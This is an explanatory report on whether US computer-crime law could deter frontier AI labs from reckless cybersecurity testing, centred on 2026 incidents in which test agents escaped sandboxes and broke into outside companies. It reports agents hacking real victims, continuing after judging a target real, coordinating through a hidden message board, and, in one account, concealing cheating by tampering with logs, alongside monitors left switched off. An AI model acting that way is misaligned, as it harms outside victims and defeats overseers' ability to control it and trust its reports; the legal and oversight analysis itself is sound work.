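# Can criminal law deter frontier AI labs from reckless testing of offensive capabilities?

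## The 2026 incidents and the legal terms needed to judge them

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly test how well those models can break into computers. In an offensive-capability test, staff direct an agent (an AI model that takes actions on computers by itself) to find and exploit weaknesses in software. They run it in a sandbox, an environment that should have no route to outside systems, and use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs before release. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into the computers of real outside organisations during testing. A person who did this on purpose would risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal hacking statute. It is much less clear whether anyone at a lab commits a crime when no person picked the victim, and even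 less clear whether the prospect of charges would make labs test more carefully.

The question became practical in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the intruder was a group of AI agents it was testing. Reporters raised computer-crime law within days. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, considered how people would have treated a foreign state that did the same thing, and said the act was probably a criminal violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have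 broken state and federal law. They said Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff instructed models to hack as part of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described a test that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The intended targets were inside the sandbox, and according to KQED, the models had no instructions to leave it or to break into another company. A prosecutor would want the exact wording of the prompt, but OpenAI left it out of its technical report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Some agents described the attack in their written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but criminal courts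 try people and companies, so the relevant state of mind is that of OpenAI's staff.

The staff had also removed or left off several safeguards. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full ability. It also did not run the monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and flag misconduct, though it already used them on much of its other internal work. In its fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and tooling.

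These omissions carry different legal weight. Turning off the filters has a purpose, since a test with them on shows little about what a model can do at full strength. OpenAI gave no comparable reason for leaving the monitors off. However, its estimate is weaker evidence of what it could have caught in July, because it improved the monitors after the attack and with that attack in mind.

According to OpenAI, the agents had working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, ran their own code on its servers on 11 July, and had spread across several groups of machines by 12 July. California's attorney general says the attack lasted about two and a half days, while eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that Hugging Face puts it at five days. The figures may differ because they count from different starting points. Forlini reported that METR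 and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI asked to study the episode, found that about 700 agents took part.

The agents did real but limited damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI added that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. It also found that the agents used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read.

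Hugging Face's security team was the first to detect the intrusion, and stopped it without knowing whose agents were behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, Forlini reported. Two days later an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own network prompted an investigation, which led back to Hugging Face on 20 July. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED found that the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

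The earlier warnings matter most for criminal law. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios. By 4 July, the agents' activity had knocked out an internal system. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the system and resumed testing. OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

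So about six weeks before the attack, knowledge of an escape was divided among different people at OpenAI. The company has come close to conceding fault on this point. It wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and it used "should have" in its own post the same day.

### What California alleges

Everything above comes from accounts by OpenAI and its victim, or from reporting on them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes further in a civil suit he filed against OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads the facts "based on information and belief", which means that the state believes them but has not yet proved them.

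Bonta mainly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has stressed that its agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. Both can be true, because a lab may have good reason to expect that an agent will find a weakness without knowing which one.

California Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Only someone who has seen a sign can ignore it, and in criminal law the difference between ignoring and missing it can decide whether there was an offence at all. Bonta further alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, put growth ahead of safety, and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. He says its agents had other targets,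 including foreign government databases of health information, apparently referring to the breach of an Australian Medicare portal. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI's own account is that it learned this from its own alert on 19 July.

Bonta's most striking allegation is that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This account of the admission comes from an opponent in litigation, so for now it remains an allegation. The figure does not necessarily mean 80 break-ins, because an agent can escape its limits without harming an outsider. The episodes would help show what OpenAI's staff knew in July only if enough of them happened before then and the people running the test had heard of them.

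OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, did not address the figure in the reply quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company also pointed to its technical report, the independent study and its notices to affected organisations.

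### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The other labs' incidents partly support Pusateri, though most of them began differently. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic says that neither company knew this. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

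In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after writing in its reasoning that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

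Anthropic named precautions that could have prevented the incidents, including two ordinary ones, checking every route to the internet before testing began and monitoring the logs live. TechSpot reported that the company later called the incidents a "failure of operational security".

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and withdrew part of its July explanation, which had judged the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Its researchers now found that the models had explained away strong evidence that their surroundings were real, and had continued with the task where harm could follow. They called the second pattern "recklessness". That word describes the models' behavior and does not settle whether any person was reckless in the legal sense. Anthropic's prior knowledge may matter more to a lawyer. It had described milder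 forms of the same conduct in documents published with earlier models, so it knew of the tendency, although its pre-release checks had given no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic also raised its July assessment of the harm from Opus 4.7, which had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

A further incident took place outside Anthropic's own testing programme. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the connection was not caused by a wrong setting.

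Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had hacked another company. In a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the same testing company. *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (Reuters) relayed press reports that the model had made changes inside the victim's systems. A reporter told the public radio station WUWM (2026) that Meta would not give more detail about what the model did. In September, Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that there were three companies.

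The table sets out the incidents in the four respects that a prosecutor would look at first. It leaves out California's allegations.

| Incident | What people at the lab ordered | What they knew beforehand | Harm to outsiders | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hacking of test targets inside a sandbox, with attack filters off | One team had seen agents reach the internet in late May; on-call staff let a test continue after an alert on 27 June | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers; four private repositories downloaded; four accounts used on other services | Hugging Face disclosed the breach; OpenAI named itself five days later |
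| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | An attack on a fictional company, with no stated limits on where to search | Anthropic says it did not know of the open connection | Credentials and user data taken; records deleted | Anthropic, after its own review |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | The same kind of exercise | The same | Malicious package run on 15 systems; a security company's database entered | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, internal research model | The same kind of exercise | The same | One company's application compromised | Anthropic |
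| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | The same kind of exercise | Prompt stated there was no internet access | Outside systems entered | Anthropic, in September |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | A cybersecurity test run by Irregular | Meta calls the open connection inadvertent | One company hacked; internal systems reportedly changed | Meta, in a statement to the press |
| Google, Gemini | A test; instructions unclear | Unclear | Three companies' systems entered, by press account | Google confirmed it |

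### Four states of mind

The second and third columns matter because most serious crimes require the prosecution to prove a state of mind, called the mental element or *mens rea*, along with the act. The usual American terms for these states of mind come from the Model Penal Code, a model statute completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many state legislatures have borrowed from it. Congress writes its own mental elements into federal crimes, often in similar words. The Code has four grades of mental element, and a man burning garden rubbish near his neighbour's wooden fence can illustrate all of them.

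He acts with purpose if he aims to burn the fence. He acts with knowledge if he only wants to get rid of the rubbish, but has heaped it against the fence and is practically certain that the fence will burn too. He is reckless if the heap stands some way off and he sees the wind carrying sparks towards the fence, realises the fence might catch fire, and lights the heap anyway. In the Code's terms, he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. He is negligent if he never thinks about the wind, but any reasonable person in his place would have.

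For criminal negligence, the failure to see the risk must be a gross departure from reasonable care, which is harder to prove than the negligence a neighbour would need to show when suing for the price of the fence. The risk must also be "unjustifiable". A firefighter who lights a controlled burn to save a village may be justified in putting the fence at risk, and labs can argue that testing dangerous abilities before release serves a similar purpose. That argument may excuse running a test with the filters off, but it is a much weaker excuse for running one without monitoring it.

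Nothing the labs have admitted suggests that anyone intended to attack Hugging Face or the other victims, or was practically certain that an attack would happen. The dispute is over the two lower grades of fault, recklessness and negligence. For OpenAI, the answer depends largely on how its on-call staff understood the alert of 27 June. Letting the test run begins to look like recklessness if they saw a danger to outside companies, but not if they saw only a nuisance on their own network. Anthropic's staff say they did not know the connection was open, which makes negligence the more natural charge, where the law has such a charge.

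### Settlements, punishment and deterrence

Prosecutors can resolve a criminal case against a company without a trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they file charges and then drop them if the company meets set terms, such as paying a fine and changing its practices. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), the company accepts similar terms and prosecutors file no charges.

Whether any of these outcomes would be a success depends on whether the goal is punishment or deterrence. Punishment penalizes a company for a wrong it has already done, while deterrence changes what that company, or others watching it, will do next. A lab that pays a large fine and treats it as an operating expense has been punished but not deterred, whereas a lab that starts monitoring every test because its lawyers fear an indictment has been deterred without being punished. The threat of prosecution can affect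 only people's choices, and the relevant choices in these incidents were fairly mundane: whether to check a connection, run a monitor, or stop a test after an alert.

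## Four views on prosecuting AI companies for attacks by their models

Few people in the debate deny that people made those choices. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told a House committee on 2 December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Lawyers and legislators disagree about whether making such decisions badly is already a crime, whether Congress should make it one, and whether lawsuits and regulators would handle it better.

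### Existing law may already reach reckless testing

Michael Zweiback used to head the cyber and intellectual property section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles. In Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story, he said the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent gets loose and does substantial damage to other companies, he said, the department must decide whether to make an example of the developer, which leaves much to prosecutors' discretion.

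The facts resemble an ordinary hacking case. *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, a July commentary by Joe Patrice in Above the Law, compared OpenAI's announcement with the elements of a CFAA offence. The agents entered another company's computers without permission, used stolen credentials and took information. The statute requires neither malice nor profit, and prosecutors have used it in weaker cases. They charged the activist Aaron Swartz with 13 felonies for bulk-downloading academic articles that he had a right to read. Patrice added that the models were plainly trying to get in. He cited the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions, regardless of whether it has an inner life.

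A prosecutor would still have to prove the mental state of people at the lab. In Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity and AI governance lawyer at Rimon Law, offers a way to do so. He argues that only the first lab to have such an incident could say it did not know its model might behave that way. After a second, third or fourth incident, he says, every lab knows what these models can do, so he would treat a further break-in as "at a minimum knowing". He accepts that applying the CFAA could be complicated.

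Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, made a point similar to Tucker's by comparing AI companies to tiger owners. A tiger's owner may not want it to hurt anyone, but is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked. Nelson was not sure that AI models are quite as dangerous as tigers, but he thought the comparison was a decent framework.

Kajunju's argument is stronger for future tests than for those in July. The labs began publishing their incidents only on 21 July, so OpenAI's staff could not have learned from rivals' reports before the Hugging Face attack. A prosecutor would have to rely on OpenAI's own warnings in May and June. If those warnings showed staff only that such tests can lead to attacks, and not that this one was practically certain to, the staff would more naturally be called reckless than knowing. That would bring Kajunju's argument close to Zweiback's,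 which rests on recklessness.

### Existing law does not fit

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department who specialises in cybersecurity law, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies was trying to break into anyone's systems. Both base their views on the fact that no person directed the intrusions.

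Their reasoning relies on what prosecutors must prove in a hacking case. The statute punishes what people do knowingly or intentionally, and Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says nobody at the company knew before 20 July that its agents had been inside Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had stopped them. If that is true, no human defendant meets the standard. A prosecutor might point to the agents' own apparent purpose instead, but Raj expects that a court would find it hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reported in August that a federal appeals court had held in another case that the "accessing" under the CFAA is done by a person, not the AI tool. That still leaves the problem of deciding which person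 did it.

Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that agents found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to conceal it, partly by interfering with logs. A defence lawyer could argue that staff cannot knowingly commit an act that their software concealed from them. The prosecution could reply that launching 10,000 hacking agents without the available monitors was itself reckless.

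Although Patrice found that the facts closely matched the elements of a crime, he concluded that OpenAI and its staff had "a very good case" against criminal responsibility. He likened a test without safeguards to a carmaker's crash test, noted that OpenAI had tried to contain its models, and saw no hallmarks of criminal recklessness. But he wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings, which are now the main evidence on recklessness.

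Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* warned that courts would struggle to decide whether the person behind a misbehaving agent could be criminally liable. ("Scienter" means a guilty state of mind.) *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, August 2026), treated a company's liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as an open question.

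Bailey is not sure an amendment would help either, because laws such as the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. Security researchers long had the opposite complaint, that the CFAA was too broad, and Bailey helped write the policies that steered federal prosecutors away from charging researchers who act in good faith.

### Congress should write a new crime

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want Congress to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Graham (2026) reports on their bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

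Hawley argues that an AI model is a product. At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, he said that the makers of a model that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank should be responsible if they built it recklessly (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He also complained that AI executives announce that their product is out of control, then say that they are not responsible for it (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, made a similar complaint at the House hearing in December. He said that companies that leave gaps in their own systems cannot use the excuse that their models are too strong or unpredictable to control.

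Congress could meet Bailey and Raj's objection by creating a new crime with recklessness as its mental element. Prosecutors would then examine how a lab prepared and supervised a test, and would not have to show that anyone meant to enter a particular victim's computers. Hawley's outline takes a similar approach and would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also suggests that Congress may need to act, because hacking law was written on the assumption that a human intended the break-in. With a clear statute, labs would also know in advance what they must not do, whereas in a prosecution under the CFAA they would find out only when a court ruled.

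Liu reported that Hawley summed up his principle at the September hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". This is a good argument for compensation, which civil courts already award, but it does not explain why anyone should be convicted of a crime. The senators' better argument is about incentives. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties said that civil and criminal liability together would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by their agents. Criminal liability is worth adding only if the threat of conviction would change companies' behavior in ways that the threat of damages would not.

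The bill has opponents in Hawley's own party. In the week of the hearing, President Trump hosted AI executives who signed a set of safety commitments that he called "morally binding", and most of the other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed competition with China. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican in the House, wants to know where existing laws fall short before Congress adds new ones, and he named the CFAA among the laws to try first. He also doubts that a rule that takes two or three years to write will still suit the technology once the rule is ready. House Democrats have promised investigations and new rules starting in January, but the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November, would enforce its duties with civil penalties.

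### Civil and regulatory law should do most of the work

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators at the September hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI would make it "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". He nonetheless recommended mostly civil remedies. The substitution supplies an element missing from the criminal case, a guilty mind, which the law does not yet recognise in an AI agent. Ohm said that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human defendants, could limit it.

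Civil law has fewer of these difficulties. Ohm pointed to state negligence and product-liability claims, and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices. He also proposed amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack. Where agents cause serious physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, he recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably fall outside that rule unless a court counted a site that hosts AI models as critical infrastructure. For most of the 2026 incidents, Ohm's approach would therefore depend on negligence claims and regulators.

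A negligence claim depends on whether the lab failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that more frequent incidents would make foreseeability easier to argue. Kajunju draws on the same history, but a civil claimant needs to prove much less from it, only that a reasonable lab would have seen the danger. The claimant also doesn't always have to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. She told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share.

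Supporters of civil liability differ over its form. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply the rules for activities such as blasting, where the operator pays for harm even when not at fault. Ramakrishnan, of Yale Law School, prefers negligence because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks liability can work, but only if the law changes. Ohm would rather have clear legislation than wait for what he called "a lot of confusing case law".

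Pending lawsuits may produce some of that case law. Besides California's suit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. The group is not asking for money, but wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the victim, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). Private lawsuits deter only if someone is willing to bring them, and Hugging Face may be reluctant to sue OpenAI because OpenAI is its customer. Regulators and attorneys general can act without a willing victim, which is one reason to give them a large role in enforcement.

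### What the labs say for themselves

The labs describe the intrusions as testing accidents. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", Meta blamed a contractor's misconfiguration, and Anthropic accepted that its operational security had failed. OpenAI agrees that the Hugging Face breach was serious but says the September lawsuit is "completely without merit". Johnson expects that the labs, if charged, would argue that nothing they did showed an attempt to commit a crime or to authorise access to anyone's systems.

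OpenAI's other defence, from its reply to California's suit, is that every major lab shares the problem. In a negligence case, what competitors do is some evidence of what is reasonable, so a lab that ran its tests much as its rivals did will say that it cannot have departed grossly from ordinary care. But the reply also helps Kajunju, because if every lab has identified the problem, every lab knows about it. It is also hard to call a problem both shared and "unprecedented", unless the two words apply to different dates. OpenAI's behaviour in July may have been unprecedented, while a similar incident at any lab today would be an instance of the shared problem.

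OpenAI is conciliatory about new legislation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify on 30 September, and a spokesperson said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before. The same spokesperson told Roll Call that OpenAI wanted to work with Hawley and others on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". That statement commits OpenAI to very little on criminal liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that the AI labs are asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposes.

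### Where the views part

Five disagreements separate these positions.

- The mental element is the most basic. Kajunju thinks that a lab's awareness of past incidents can supply it, while Bailey and Raj look for a person who meant the break-in to happen. Hawley and Murphy would have Congress legislate, and Ohm would do without proof of fault for the worst harms.
- It is also unclear whom to charge. The candidates include the company, the executives who set its priorities, the engineers who let a test continue, and the contractor who left a connection open. Zweiback speaks of making an example of a company, whereas Hawley's bill would reach users as well as developers.
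- Even a sound charge deters nobody if prosecutors are unlikely to bring it. Zweiback leaves this to the Justice Department's discretion. The attorney general has promised to investigate any crime connected with AI, but the FBI director has suggested that the bureau will concentrate on models built for criminal purposes, and by late September it had announced no investigation, Tucker reported.
- The senators assume that penalties change what companies do. Supporters of civil liability assume the same of damages. Neither side has shown that a criminal conviction would add much to a large civil judgment, or that either would reach the engineer deciding whether to stop a test.
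- Then there is disclosure. Ohm could compare the incident reports to a confession because OpenAI and outside researchers had published so much detail. A lab that expects prosecutors to read its next report may write a shorter one, or look less hard for incidents in its own logs. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, already worries that many incidents never become public, and he would be unlikely to accept a system that relies on labs to volunteer them.

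## Whether the US hacking statute covers an attack that no person ordered

Michael Zweiback thinks federal prosecutors already have statutes that reach reckless testing, while Leonard Bailey would not bring a CFAA charge as the law stands. The text of the CFAA mostly supports Bailey. It makes recklessly causing damage an offence, but only if the person intentionally got into the computer. The statute has no offence of reckless access, so it does not cover a lab that recklessly risks its agents getting into a stranger's computer.

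### Four offences that could apply

Four of the Act's offences could apply to a break-in by an agent. They protect any computer connected to the internet, according to *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a guide for members of Congress. The table gives the mental state each offence requires and the maximum prison term for a first offence, based on the official text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*.

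| Offence | Mental state for access | Mental state for damage | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, 1030(a)(2)(C) | Intentional | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| Intentional damage, 1030(a)(5)(A) | No access needed, but the defendant must knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intentional | 1 year, or 10 if it causes a listed harm; 20 years or life for some injuries and deaths |
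| Reckless damage, 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless | 1 year, or 5 if it causes a listed harm |
| Damage and loss, 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None | 1 year |

An earlier conviction under the Act raises the maximum prison term to 10 years for obtaining information and for causing damage and loss, and to at least 20 years for the other two offenses.

A prosecutor could easily reach the longer prison terms. Obtaining information carries up to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage, was furthering another crime or a tort, or took information worth more than $5,000. The harms that raise the term for intentional or reckless damage include losses of $5,000 in a year, damage to ten or more computers, physical injury, and a threat to public health or safety. Losses include a victim's reasonable costs of investigating and repairing a breach, so a company that hires outside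 experts could pass $5,000 within days.

"Damage" also has a broad meaning, covering any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. According to Berris, a federal court in New York read it to include cases where a computer no longer responds only to its owner's commands. On that reading, the agents damaged the Hugging Face servers on which they ran their own code. Copying the company's code repositories fits the information offence better, since even reading data on a screen counts as "obtaining" it.

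Once prosecutors have shown that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, they have little left to prove about that person's state of mind. In *United States v. Willis* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the offence of obtaining information from a computer requires only an intent to get unauthorised access, whatever the defendant planned to do with the information. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), cited by the law professor Orin Kerr (2003), an appeals court held that defendants who knew they had no right to be in a computer could not defend a damage charge by saying they never meant to harm it.

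The intentional-damage offence is the only one of the four that does not require access, but prosecutors would have to prove that someone wanted to cause damage. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in *QVC v. Resultly* (2015) that damage caused by "mere recklessness or negligence" is not enough, and no evidence so far suggests that anyone at a lab wanted to harm an outside company. The defendant must also know about the transmission. In Berris's example, a person who forwards an email without realising that it contains malware almost certainly commits no offence. Anthropic's staff were in a similar position when Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public registry, if they really did not know that the model could reach the internet.

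### What "intentionally" covers

The federal computer-crime law of 1984 applied to people who "knowingly" accessed a computer. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in the offences that matter here. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a case about an early internet worm, the Second Circuit consulted the Senate report to find out why. The senators wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access and focus on people with "a clear intent to enter" someone else's files without permission.

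When Congress limited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to intentional access, it was worried about users who stumbled into the wrong file, and it can hardly have had in mind software that picks its own targets. Still, it chose to leave out careless access, and a lab that fails to check an internet connection before a test has been careless. Similarly, victims can sue hackers under the Act, but nobody can use it to sue over the negligent design of software.

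The defendant must also know that the access is unauthorised. Kerr found that most statutes of this kind require knowledge of both the access and the lack of authorisation. For the information, reckless-damage, and damage-and-loss offences, the charging rule in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors requires that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

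The manual suggests proving this knowledge by showing that the victim had technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed, that someone told the defendant to stay away, or that the defendant's own words and behaviour reveal what he knew. In an ordinary hacking case, the technology is often enough, because a person who gets past a password prompt has seen it. When agents broke into Hugging Face, however, it was the agents that encountered the barriers. Staff who read the logs a week later learned about the barriers too late for that knowledge to count.

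The Justice Department's May 2022 charging policy is only guidance. It gives defendants no rights, and the department could rewrite it. A rewrite would not help prosecutors much, since they would still have to prove intentional access under the statute. They must also consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing a CFAA charge.

Some of the department's other guidance favours prosecution, directing prosecutors to consider the deterrent value of a case, including whether the conduct belongs to "a new or expanding area of criminal activity". Cohen and colleagues report that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer". But the order applies only where the access or damage is already illegal and, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out in its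 client advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), does not expand the scope of the Act.

### Authorisation after *Van Buren*

Prosecutors would find it easier to show that the access was unauthorised. The Supreme Court's main decision on the subject, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), concerned a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court reversed his conviction. It described authorisation as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular area of it. Someone who is allowed to enter therefore does not violate the statute by doing so for an improper purpose.

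A password clearly counts as a gate, but the Court did not decide whether a contract or a workplace policy could too. Lower courts have disagreed since, according to Berris. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that the ban on access "without authorization" does not apply to public websites. A federal court in Utah read the ban more broadly, holding that a jury could find access unauthorised where someone guessed the addresses of pages that were obviously meant to be private.

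These disagreements would matter for an agent that escaped its sandbox and only read public web pages, which would probably not be unauthorised access. They matter much less for the Hugging Face attack, where the agents used stolen credentials to get into servers that outsiders had no right to enter. That access was unauthorised on any reading of *Van Buren*, but prosecutors would still have to connect it to a person who intended it.

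### The student whose worm got out of hand

The closest precedent is the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell. In November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how poor internet security was.

Morris tried to keep the worm from causing trouble. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. He worried that other programmers would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it install another anyway every seventh time it got that report. But the worm checked the same machines far more often than he expected, so copies piled up and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous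 anti-worm instructions, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

A jury convicted Morris under the 1986 version of the Act. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit held that he had to intend only the access, because Congress had attached a mental element to both the access and the damage in the 1984 law but only to the access in 1986. Congress has since divided the damage offence into three, and today's damage-and-loss offence comes closest to the one Morris committed.

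Much of this would help a prosecutor in a case against a lab. Morris did not choose the individual machines or instruct the worm after releasing it, yet the court treated its break-ins as his own access. That answers the simplest version of the labs' defence, that nobody at the company picked the victim. Morris was convicted despite his research purpose, though prosecutors now have a policy of declining cases of good-faith security research. He was also convicted despite his attempts to limit the worm, so a lab whose sandbox failed could not expect to escape conviction just because it had built one.

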